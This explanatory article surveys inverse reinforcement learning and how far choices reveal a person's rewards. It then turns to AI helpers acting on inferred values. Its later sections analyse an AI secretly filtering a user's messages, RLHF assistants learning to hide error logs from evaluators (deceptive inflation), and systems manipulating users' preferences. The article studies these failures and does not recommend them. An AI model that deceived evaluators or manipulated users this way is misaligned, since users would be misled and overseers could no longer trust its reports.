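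Economists in this field usually want to predict the effects of a change nobody has tried. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so its records contain little evidence of how Danes would behave under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax and then simulated other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most Danes, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Computer scientists more often want a reward function that a machine can maximise. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' preferences among routes, and the resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

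### From rewards to choices and back

Both fields assume that people look ahead. Let p(s′ | s, a) be the transition probabilities and γ the discount factor. The best total a person can expect from state s satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ·Σ p(s′ | s, a)·V(s′)].

The quantity in brackets is written Q(s, a). It is the value of taking action a now and choosing well from then on.

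Someone who followed this equation exactly would nearly always do the same thing in the same state, and real people don't. Researchers therefore usually assume the *softmax* rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ).

Here σ measures how variable her choices are. If σ is 1 and one of two actions has a Q higher by 1, she takes that action about 73% of the time. If she allows for this variability in her own future choices, the Bellman equation has V(s) = σ·ln Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ) in place of the maximum.

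Economists attribute variation in a person's choices to things she knows and they don't, such as a headache that makes her avoid the noisy train. On this view she always takes the best action. In inverse reinforcement learning, the usual derivation gives her a direct preference for varying what she does, though some researchers treat the variation as error. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake, but they show that unobserved factors and a taste for variety lead to the same formulas, so we can't tell from the pattern of her choices which explanation is right.

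To estimate a reward function, researchers start with a guess, solve the Bellman equation, and compare the predicted choices with the real ones. They often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as travel time and motorway miles. If real drivers cover more motorway miles than the simulated ones, they raise the weight on motorways and solve the equation again. Ziebart and colleagues used this kind of method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes set aside for testing.

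### What choices leave open

Rearranging the softmax rule shows what the choices reveal:

ln[π(a | s)/π(a′ | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]/σ.

The left-hand side is the log odds of choosing one action over another. We can infer only differences in Q from it, and Q combines what the person wants, what she expects and how much she cares about the future.

Suppose studying now for an exam next year lowers a student's utility by 1. Passing is worth R to her, she thinks studying raises her chance of passing by q, and she weights next year's utility by γ. The benefit of studying is then γ·q·R. If γ is 0.9, q is 0.5 and R is 4, the benefit is 1.8, so she studies. The benefit is also 1.8 if she thinks studying helps less (q = 0.2) but values passing at 10, or if she cares half as much about next year (γ = 0.45) but values passing at 8. We can't tell which of these cases is true from her decision to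 study.

Knowing a person's beliefs and discount factor still isn't enough to determine their rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show why by counting unknowns in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. With n states and k actions in each, there are n·k rewards to find. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so we observe only n·(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one free number for each state.

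We can use this freedom by taking any function f over states and replacing the reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·Σ p(s′ | s, a)·f(s′) − f(s).

Her behaviour stays the same because the additions largely cancel along a path. The first step adds γ·f(s₁) − f(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²·f(s₂) − γ·f(s₁). Each positive term cancels the next negative one, so over a long enough path only −f(s₀) remains. Every plan that starts from s₀ changes in value by this same amount, so the plans' order and the differences between their values don't change. Computer scientists call adding such terms *reward shaping*. Cao and colleagues proved that, when the transition probabilities, discount factor and σ are known, the reward functions that produce a given softmax policy differ only by such terms.

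In Keramati and Gutkin's model of thirst, for example, the reward is the relief that drinking brings. Setting f = D, where D is their measure of drive, turns this reward into −(1 − γ)·D(H_{t+1}), a penalty for being thirsty. So a woman who enjoys relief but doesn't mind thirst will make the same choices as one who minds thirst but doesn't enjoy relief.

### A commuter and some roadworks

Shaping can also move value from one domain to another. Suppose a commuter can drive to work over a bridge, which gets her there early with probability 0.9, or through a tunnel, which does so with probability 0.6. She nearly always takes the bridge. If she values arriving early at 1 and everything else at 0, the bridge is worth 0.9 to her and the tunnel 0.6.

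Now let f be 1 when she has arrived early and 0 in every other state, and ignore discounting because the trip is short. Shaping removes the reward for arriving early, since 1 − 1 = 0, and adds a reward of 0.9 for taking the bridge and 0.6 for taking the tunnel. This turns a preference about the world into a preference about actions that fits her choices equally well. Only the difference of 0.3 matters, so we can describe the new commuter as someone who simply likes taking the bridge.

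Roadworks then reduce the bridge's chance of getting her there early from 0.9 to 0.3. The table gives the share of mornings on which each commuter would take the bridge if σ is 0.1.

| Situation | Values arriving early | Values taking the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 95% | 95% |
| Roadworks on the bridge | 5% | 95% |
| Normal traffic, with a bridge toll worth 0.4 to her | 27% | 27% |

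The reward for taking the bridge reflected the old traffic conditions. Shaping uses the transition probabilities, so two reward functions that are equivalent under one set of probabilities can lead to different choices under another.

The toll has the same effect on both commuters because it subtracts a known amount from the reward and doesn't change the traffic. A researcher could therefore predict the toll's effect without knowing which of the two a commuter is. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues on which predictions can be made without this kind of knowledge.

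Even the roadworks don't distinguish between all the domains. A commuter who wants to see an early time on the office clock, or to feel unhurried when she sits down, would also switch to the tunnel. The roadworks change how her actions affect the world, but the clock is still accurate. If it ran so slow that it showed an early time whichever way she came, a commuter who cared only about the time it showed would have no reason to prefer either route.

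The prediction also depends on when we look. On the first morning she may not have heard about the roadworks, and for a week afterwards she may turn towards the bridge out of habit. Someone who recorded only those mornings would probably conclude that she liked the bridge.

### Assumptions that settle the reward

Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs about the results of their actions match the true probabilities. Researchers can then estimate those probabilities from records of what happened. They also often choose the discount factor in advance. Sometimes they can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Anderson and colleagues assumed that professional tennis players want to win each game they serve, and inferred the players' beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained some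 poor choices of serve.

Once beliefs and discounting are fixed, knowing the reward for one action in each state, called an *anchor action*, is enough to infer the other rewards from choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serialised fiction, in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) use quitting as the anchor action. A reader can always quit, and they set the reward for quitting and all rewards after it to zero.

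For example, suppose a reader reads the current episode with probability 0.8 and quits with probability 0.2. At the next episode, she would quit with probability 0.3. Let σ be 1 and γ be 0.9.

1. Quitting has Q = 0 by assumption, so reading has Q = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39.
2. The softmax rule gives V = Q(quit) − ln π(quit), so reaching the next episode is worth −ln 0.3 = 1.20.
3. The reward for reading the current episode is what remains of its Q after subtracting the discounted future: 1.39 − 0.9 × 1.20 = 0.30.

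Most of the value of reading this episode therefore comes from being able to go on with the story.

The anchor has to be right, though. Suppose her reward for quitting is actually −1, because she hates abandoning a story. Repeating the calculation gives a reward of 0.20 for reading, and this version fits her choices exactly as well, so we couldn't tell from those choices that an anchor of 0 was wrong. Now suppose the publisher announces that the current episode is the last, so that after reading it she no longer has to choose whether to quit. We would predict that she reads it with probability 0.57 if we set the reward for quitting to 0, and 0.77 if we set it to −1.

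### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another approach is to rule out rewards for actions. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proved that a reward learned in one environment also produces the right behaviour under any other transition probabilities if the true reward depends only on the state, the learned reward does too, and the original environment meets a condition they call *decomposability*. This condition holds, for example, if every state can be reached from every other and the person can stay where she is.

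When each action has only one possible result, being able to stay put helps to identify the reward. If both the true and the learned reward depend only on the state, the amount that shaping adds, γ·f(s′) − f(s), must be the same whichever action she takes. Staying put adds γ·f(s) − f(s), so moving to s′ adds the same amount only if f(s′) = f(s). If she can get from any state to any other, f is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

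Fu and colleagues' algorithm trains one program to imitate an expert and another to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the expert's. The second program's score has the form g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s), so that h can absorb any shaping and leave the reward in g. According to Rawat and Rust, the reward from this method let a simulated four-legged "ant" learn to crawl after the researchers disabled two of its legs, while an ant trained only to imitate the expert failed completely.

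The commuter example shows why a state-only reward isn't enough by itself. If the model includes "on the bridge" as a state, a state-only reward for being there fits her normal mornings as well as wanting to arrive early does. Her commute doesn't meet the condition, because she can't stop on the bridge. If she could park halfway across, she might stay if she loved being there, but she would drive on if she wanted to arrive early.

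We should not always want a state-only reward. Fu and colleagues proved that a reward that carries over to all transition probabilities must be state-only, but their proof assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. A woman who keeps a promise for its own sake has a reward for an action, and that reward would also carry over. If we ruled out such rewards, we would have to look for some state of the world that she was trying to bring about.

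Later researchers have kept the restriction to state-only rewards in some settings and relaxed it in others. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still relies on it to recover the reward up to a constant, while *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) re-examines the conditions the environment must meet and proposes a hybrid method for transferring rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that Fu and colleagues' guarantee of recovering the true reward requires both a state-only reward and actions whose results are certain, and that economic applications rarely meet both conditions. Lee and colleagues were able to use a version of the algorithm that includes rewards for actions, but only because the reader's option to quit served as an anchor.

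### One person in several environments

A researcher who can change the environment can rely less on assumptions. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish between ambiguities that a better experiment can remove and those that no experiment can. No experiment can determine the scale and zero point of the rewards, or rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to recover the reward only up to scale and zero point, and only when the agent does care about something.

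Their example of a removable ambiguity is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y a little and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that it does value y. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, which gives an idea of how much less it values y than x.

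If the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, very few experiments are needed to infer how much the agent values each state. The agent first chooses between staying in one state and moving to another. A single experiment can include many such pairs, so a knockout tournament finds the best and worst states in a few rounds. The agent then chooses between staying in each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, which is how von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory turns preferences into numbers. Each of these experiments halves the range in which each state's value can lie. With 100 states, it would take about 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to fix every other value to within one hundredth of the difference between them.

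This procedure assumes that rewards depend only on the state, so it measures how much an agent values different states without testing whether states are the right domain. It also assumes that the agent always chooses optimally and understands each new environment.

Cao and colleagues allow rewards for actions too. They proved that watching someone in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities, or with two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are not enough. If shaping the true reward by one function in the first environment gives the same reward as shaping it by another function in the second, that reward fits the person's behaviour in both.

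The commuter example shows how choices in two environments can separate the value of an outcome from the value of an action. Let w be the value she places on arriving early and k the value she places on taking the bridge for its own sake. Her log odds of taking the bridge are (0.3w + k)/σ in normal traffic and (−0.3w + k)/σ during the roadworks. Suppose she takes the bridge on 95% of mornings in normal traffic and 60% during the roadworks, so the log odds are 2.94 and 0.41. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w/σ ≈ 4.2, and adding them gives k/σ ≈ 1.7. She therefore cares about both, and she values taking the bridge about as much as a 40-percentage-point increase in her chance of arriving early.

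A change in traffic is informative only if it changes the gap between the bridge's chance and the tunnel's. If an accident had cut both chances, the bridge's to 0.7 and the tunnel's to 0.4, the gap would still be 0.3 and we would learn nothing new. A small change in the gap would give us only an imprecise estimate. If the bridge's chance fell only from 0.9 to 0.89, we would divide the change in her log odds by 0.01, so an error of 0.05 in measuring that change would shift our estimate of w/σ by 5. Rawat and Rust cite a similar warning by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that environments that differ enough in theory may be too alike to give good estimates from limited data.

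Researchers can also compare different people in different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions under which such comparisons determine the reward, assuming everyone compared has the same one. That assumption is plausible for several copies of a robot but much less so for commuters, some of whom may live near the bridge because they like it.

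### When the model of the person is wrong

All these results assume that we know how a person turns rewards into choices. Steinhardt and Evans describe the mistakes we can make when we don't. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a researcher who assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, he may infer that she likes its side effects, when she may have a false belief about the drug or have picked up the wrong pill. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, a researcher using an algorithm built for people with perfect memory will infer that she enjoys resetting them.

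In the café and password examples, the wrong model treats something the person did to get a result as what she wanted. Misunderstanding her plans can lead to the same error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes her real goal could do better, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, it could be less accurate than the first model. They acknowledge that close observation of how she works might reveal the goal, but warn that models with a more realistic mechanism don't always predict better in practice.

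They also simulated inference about someone who has nine days to complete a tedious task and does it on the last, using two models that differed only in the mistakes they allowed for. A perfectly rational person in their set-up would do the task at once or never. After six days of delay, the model that assumed rationality with some random noise therefore gave a very high probability that she hardly cared about the task. The model that allowed for the possibility that she gives extra weight to the present never assigned this a high probability.

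Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much error in the assumed model of choice inference can tolerate. They consider three models, one in which a person always takes the best action and two in which choices follow a softmax rule. For each, they derive exact conditions on how far real behaviour can depart from the model before the inferred reward is wrong. Their results apply to every algorithm that uses one of these models. Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone to produce a completely accurate model of human choice, so they think it is very important whether a nearly accurate one gives a nearly accurate reward.

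Two mistakes about the commuter have very different effects. If we assume that σ is 1 when it is really 0.1, our estimates of her rewards will be ten times too large, but we will predict the same choices, because her choices depend only on the ratio of reward to σ. If we believe that the bridge gets her there early with probability 0.5 rather than 0.9, and assume that she cares only about when she arrives, we will conclude that she wants to be late.

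Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward and that a more accurate model reduces them. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who showed that being wrong about which options a person has can be catastrophic. Learning the model of behaviour from the same choices as the reward runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that different combinations of planner and reward fit those choices equally well.

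### People who change their minds as time passes

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. Experiments suggest that human discounting is closer to *hyperbolic*, with weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30, and going home has 0.

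With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Before buying, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home. Her preferences depend on when she is asked, like those of the woman who planned a climb in July and dreaded it, though here the cause is discounting rather than dread. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

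Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount in any other way, inverse reinforcement learning can't generally recover enough about the reward to identify the best policy. A variation on the gym example shows how this can happen. Suppose the woman foresees that she won't exercise, so she never buys a membership. Someone who valued the benefits at 20 instead of 30 wouldn't buy one either, and wouldn't use one if she had it. Their ordinary choices are identical, but a contract that forced them to exercise would be worth 1 to the first woman and about −2.3 to the second, as each judges it at the start, so only the first would be better off with it.

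Offering such a contract would distinguish them, because only the woman who values the benefits at 30 would sign it. The offer adds an option they don't ordinarily have, much as Amin and Singh add options by moving the walls of a maze.

### Inferring values from other values

Even with a perfect model of choice, a researcher can observe only a limited number of a person's choices. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had the chance to show it. He calls predicting such values from limited evidence the *value generalization problem*. Statistics on other people can help predict how someone values familiar things, as when Spotify recommends a band, but not events that have never happened to anyone.

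People nevertheless make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. On this view, most of our values are *instrumental*: we want one thing because we expect it to help bring about another. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

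V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, according to the person's own beliefs, to the expected value of some further outcome x.

In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination. To add numbers, suppose she thinks it lowers her chance of catching flu from 0.3 to 0.1, and that having flu is worth −10 to her. If being vaccinated has no value for its own sake, its value is 0.2 × 10 = 2. An observer can reason from her values to her action, or in the other direction. She went to the clinic, so she probably wants to be vaccinated, so she probably wants to avoid flu. The observer can then predict that she will wash her hands more often in winter, which he could not infer from knowing only that she wants to be vaccinated.

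De Font-Reaulx blames the widespread use of plain utility functions for hiding this structure. Such functions can rank being vaccinated above not being vaccinated without representing why. An algorithm that observes Miriam might then treat "vaccinated" as a rewarding state in itself, the same mistake a careless observer might make about the commuter and her bridge. The Bellman equation distinguishes what is rewarding now (r) from what is valuable because of what may follow (V), so this criticism applies more to how people use the method than to its mathematics. He accepts that reinforcement learning with an explicit model of the world has the basic tools to represent these links.

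His proposal lets us extend a few known values to many new situations, provided we also know what the person believes. It is less help in identifying what the person ultimately values. Miriam may want to avoid feeling ill, to avoid infecting her grandmother, or to do what she thinks every responsible person should. Each motive would explain her vaccination, but they would lead to different predictions about her. If a new vaccine prevented flu symptoms but not transmission, protecting her grandmother would no longer give her a reason to have it.

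## Acting on the values inferred

If Miriam wants to protect her grandmother and a doctor gives her the new vaccine, she may go home satisfied with something that doesn't serve that aim. Misreading someone's motives leads a researcher to make a bad prediction, but when a helper does it, the person being helped suffers the consequences.

### What a helper might do to Alice

Suppose a helper, such as a friend or an AI system, has only seen Alice choose the treatment over doing nothing. Whether she cares about health, messages or calm, the treatment is worth 0.8 to her. The message filter is worth 1 if she wants messages and 0 otherwise, so the helper should prefer it only if more than 80% sure she wants messages. The same goes for the pill and calm. Otherwise, the treatment is the safer choice.

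But the helper, unlike Alice, can install the filter without her knowing. She will then receive good messages and believe them, so the filter is worth 1 to her if she wants either messages or calm. Let q be the probability he gives to her caring about her sister's health. The secret filter has an expected utility of 1 − q, which is higher than the treatment's when q is below 0.2. If the best available treatment had only a 0.3 chance of working, he would deceive her whenever q was below 0.7, including when he thought she probably cared about her sister's health.

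He can also combine the treatment with a secret filter, which is worth 0.8q + (1 − q). That is more than 0.8 unless he is certain that she cares only about her sister's health. This calculation leaves out what Alice could do with bad news. Suppose that on hearing it she would pay for a second treatment with a 0.5 chance of success. Honest messages then raise the chance of recovery to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the helper still prefers the filter if q is below 0.5. The comparison also assumes that a full point of utility matters equally whichever utility function Alice has, and her choices can't confirm that. If he used the filter and was wrong about her values, asking her afterwards wouldn't reveal the mistake, because she would say that her sister was well.

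If Alice values visiting her sister because she promised to, the helper can't satisfy her by going in her place. In a reward function r(s, a) inferred from her behaviour, a stands for Alice's action. If a designer copied the function into a robot and read a as the robot's action, the robot would go to the hospital itself. The helper can drive Alice there or look after her children while she is out. He could also cancel all her other plans so that she has nothing better to do, but she may not value a visit she makes out of boredom rather than because she promised.

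### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Something like the secret filter can arise when developers train AI systems by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of a system's outputs, a program learns a reward function that predicts their comparisons, and developers train the system to maximise this reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the evaluators see only part of what the system did.

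Let G(s) be the value that an evaluator places on a whole sequence of states s. She sees only observations o, and B(s | o) is the probability she gives to s after seeing them. Her estimate of the value is Σ B(s | o)·G(s), and Lang and colleagues assume that her comparisons follow a softmax rule based on these estimates. If the training method wrongly assumes that she saw everything, and each state always produces the same observation, it will learn

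G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s))·G(s′),

where O(s) is what she sees when s happens, and the sum is over all the sequences s′ that might have happened. The evaluator cares about the world, but the system learns to maximise G_obs, which depends on the world only through what she sees.

She overestimates the work when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates it when G_obs is lower. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to another policy if it increases her average overestimate and its work looks better to her. It shows *overjustification* if it reduces her average underestimate but does worse work. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures relative to a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

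In their example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on a graphics card. The evaluator values the drivers at 1, CUDA at a further 10, and a failed attempt at -5. If the assistant suppresses error messages, a failure leaves no trace in the log and its value falls to -6. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it. The table gives the expected value of each policy in two cases.

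| Policy | Real value, case 1 | How it looks, case 1 | Real value, case 2 | How it looks, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, an attempt has a 50% chance of success, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a failure is hidden behind a silent log. The true value of logging errors is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and the true value of hiding them is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3. But the evaluator values a silent log at −2, the average of −5 and 1, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. The assistant therefore learns to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. Honest logging would look better to the evaluator only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

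In case 2, an attempt has only a 10% chance of success, and she is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after installing the drivers, but she would then probably think it had hidden a failure. This leads to overjustification, where the assistant learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better to her than silence.

Alice's estimate V(h) also depends on observations, yet it ranks policies exactly as her concern for the world does. Lang and colleagues show that the same would be true of an evaluator who knew the assistant's policy and reasoned perfectly, though evaluators don't have this knowledge in practice. An evaluator who knew that the assistant always hid errors would take silence as proof of failure and would correctly value hiding them at 3.

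Lang and colleagues tested their predictions only on simulated evaluators. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) write that real people have made similar mistakes. They cite Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training language models on human feedback could lead evaluators with limited time or expertise to overrate the models' answers and programs. That experiment is evidence that the problem can occur with real evaluators, but not of how common it is in 2026, because developers have since replaced the models it tested with much more capable ones.

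### Working out what the evaluator believed

Feedback based on a false belief can still be informative if we know what the belief was. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Their approval was misleading about what the hand had done, but good evidence that they wanted it to grasp the ball.

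Knowing an evaluator's beliefs isn't always enough to infer her values. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks these two possibilities equally likely, her feedback is consistent with a value of 10 for each, but also with 30 for success with errors suppressed and −10 for success without, since both pairs average 10. An assistant trained on the second pair would suppress errors. Lang and colleagues ran four tests in which ordinary training had led to the wrong policy. Accounting for the simulated evaluator's beliefs produced the right policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck.

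Lang and Forré simplify the problem by assuming that people judge what happened by a limited number of features. Let ε_k(o) be how strongly an evaluator believes feature k to be present after seeing o, and R_k the value she places on it. Her rating is then

Σ ε_k(o)·R_k.

In one example, a child rates four stories. She gives −3 to the first, which breaks rules and teaches a moral. She gives 1 to the second, which has a non-linear plot and a moral, and 0 to the third, which is scary and has a moral. The fourth has three units of non-linearity and two of moralising, and she gives it 4. These ratings give four equations, and solving them yields values of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linearity, 1 for scariness and −1 for moralising.

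Four ratings are enough because the stories differ in independent ways. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed she was seeing. Prior knowledge can replace a missing rating. For example, if we already knew that children who like scary stories dislike morals to the same degree, we could leave out the third story.

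A feature that the evaluator never notices causes more trouble. Suppose she rates several pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that she misses. Her ratings are then consistent with any value for security flaws, including a positive one. We can solve this by adding a piece of code whose flaw she does notice, even if she still misses the first flaw, as long as we know that she missed it.

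The same method could help identify the domain of Alice's utility function. Suppose the features are her sister being well, a good message and a calm belief. In ordinary life these occur together or not at all, so we can infer only the sum of their values from her ratings. If she also rates accurate descriptions of the filter, which gives her only the message, and the pill, which gives her only the calm belief, we can work out each value separately. This requires somebody to think of including all these features, and Alice to understand the descriptions.

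The method also requires a model of what the evaluator believes. Lang and Forré suggest that this model need not use the evaluator's exact features, as long as a linear formula can translate its features into hers in a way that is consistent with her beliefs. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

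### When helping someone changes what she wants

A helper who can't cure Alice's sister might persuade Alice to care about her garden instead of her sister. If the garden does well, Alice will be satisfied. Giving Alice the pill changes a feeling that she may or may not value, whereas this persuasion changes the values by which she judges everything else. The persuasion is therefore a problem even if her utility function is purely environment-based.

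*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a separate reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ a person could be in. A cognitive state includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. An AI system's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the designer has to decide which R_θ to use to judge each step.

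In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one 100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at each step, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. If it instead judged everything by his initial preferences, it would leave him unconverted. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and convert him back if he changed his mind.

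Using initial preferences can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that acts on his initial preferences encourages him to become one. Once he does, he hates the life, which gives him a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

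They compare eight possible objectives:

| Objective | Evaluation that counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each moment | Encourages making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Can lock in old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | The one she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on it, and can still lead to bad influence |
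| Constrained real-time | Hers at each moment, if the system leaves her development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | A single one chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one she could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

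The last objective requires that, for every cognitive state θ the person could reach, the system's policy has at least as high an expected total as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one θ without making it worse for another. The requirement rules out harming any version of the person by that version's own standards. But Bob's two selves disagree so strongly about conspiracy theories that the system can only do nothing.

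We can't tell from the numbers alone whether an influence is bad. Suppose a pupil rates practising scales at −100, but his piano teacher makes him practise until he loves it and rates each session at 100. The mathematics is the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of the teacher. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples and add that the difficulty remains even if we know everything about how a person's preferences would change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that a system that respects people's agency and one that shapes what they want can satisfy their expressed preferences equally well.

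Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that each objective fails in some situation but not how often it would fail in practice. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Aiming at the world, within limits

One remedy is to infer what a person wants the world to be like and treat what she says and sees only as evidence about it. A helper who did this for Alice would have no reason to install a secret filter, because a message he faked would tell him nothing about her sister. He would still need to know what she means by "well", which raises the pointers problem.

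This remedy fails people who care about their internal states, such as those who avoided the Huntington test because they preferred uncertainty. A helper who considered only their health and finances might tell them the result anyway. But the helper can treat people's reports as evidence of their internal states without assuming that they care only about the outside world. If Alice wants to be calm, her saying that she is calm is evidence that she is, but coaching her to say it wouldn't help her.

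Another remedy is to treat some action-based values as limits on what the helper may do. Suppose Alice has refused to lie for gains worth up to 5 to her. If her objection works like a penalty, we know only that the penalty is at least 5. A helper who set it at exactly 5 would lie on her behalf for a gain of 6, but one who treated her refusal as a limit would not. The limit could be too strict, though. If her real penalty were 8 and a lie would gain her 20, the helper's refusal to lie would leave her 12 worse off.

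*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) mentions several tools for representing such values. A system can maximise one value while keeping others within a fixed range, or give some values absolute priority over others. It can use temporal logics to express wishes that extend over time, such as keeping a promise, and deontic logics to work out which duties follow from others.

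However, the limits Alice sets on her own actions don't determine what a helper may do for her or to her. She may refuse to lie but not mind if her lawyer bluffs for her. The rule that a helper shouldn't secretly filter her messages comes from what people expect of helpers, and it applies whether or not she is truthful herself.

### Whether utility is the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should aim to meet expectations of this kind instead of maximising a person's utility. They argue that people's preferences are often incomplete. Their example is someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country where she would be materially secure but have no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two and yet not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 in one country would be enough to make her choose it,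 and it probably wouldn't be. No single utility function can represent this, because it must either give one option a higher number or give both the same number.

They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty and health, so preferences are not basic. They suggest modelling a decision in stages, where a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Like de Font-Reaulx, they think that predicting what someone would want in a new situation requires knowing why she has her preferences.

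If a general-purpose assistant maximised a person's utility across many tasks and received a reward for each one, it would gain by steering her towards requests that were easy to satisfy, much as the helper steered Alice towards her garden. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such a system should instead follow the ideal of a good assistant, which would admit uncertainty about what she wants, leave hard choices to her, let her values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others. They think society should decide collectively what this ideal requires. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) continues their criticism, objecting that current training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

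Defenders of utility functions can reply that an approximation may be good enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. Defenders could also represent incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions and have the helper act only when all of them agree. That would respect the emigrant's uncertainty, but, like Carroll and colleagues' requirement of unambiguous desirability, it could often leave the helper unable to act.

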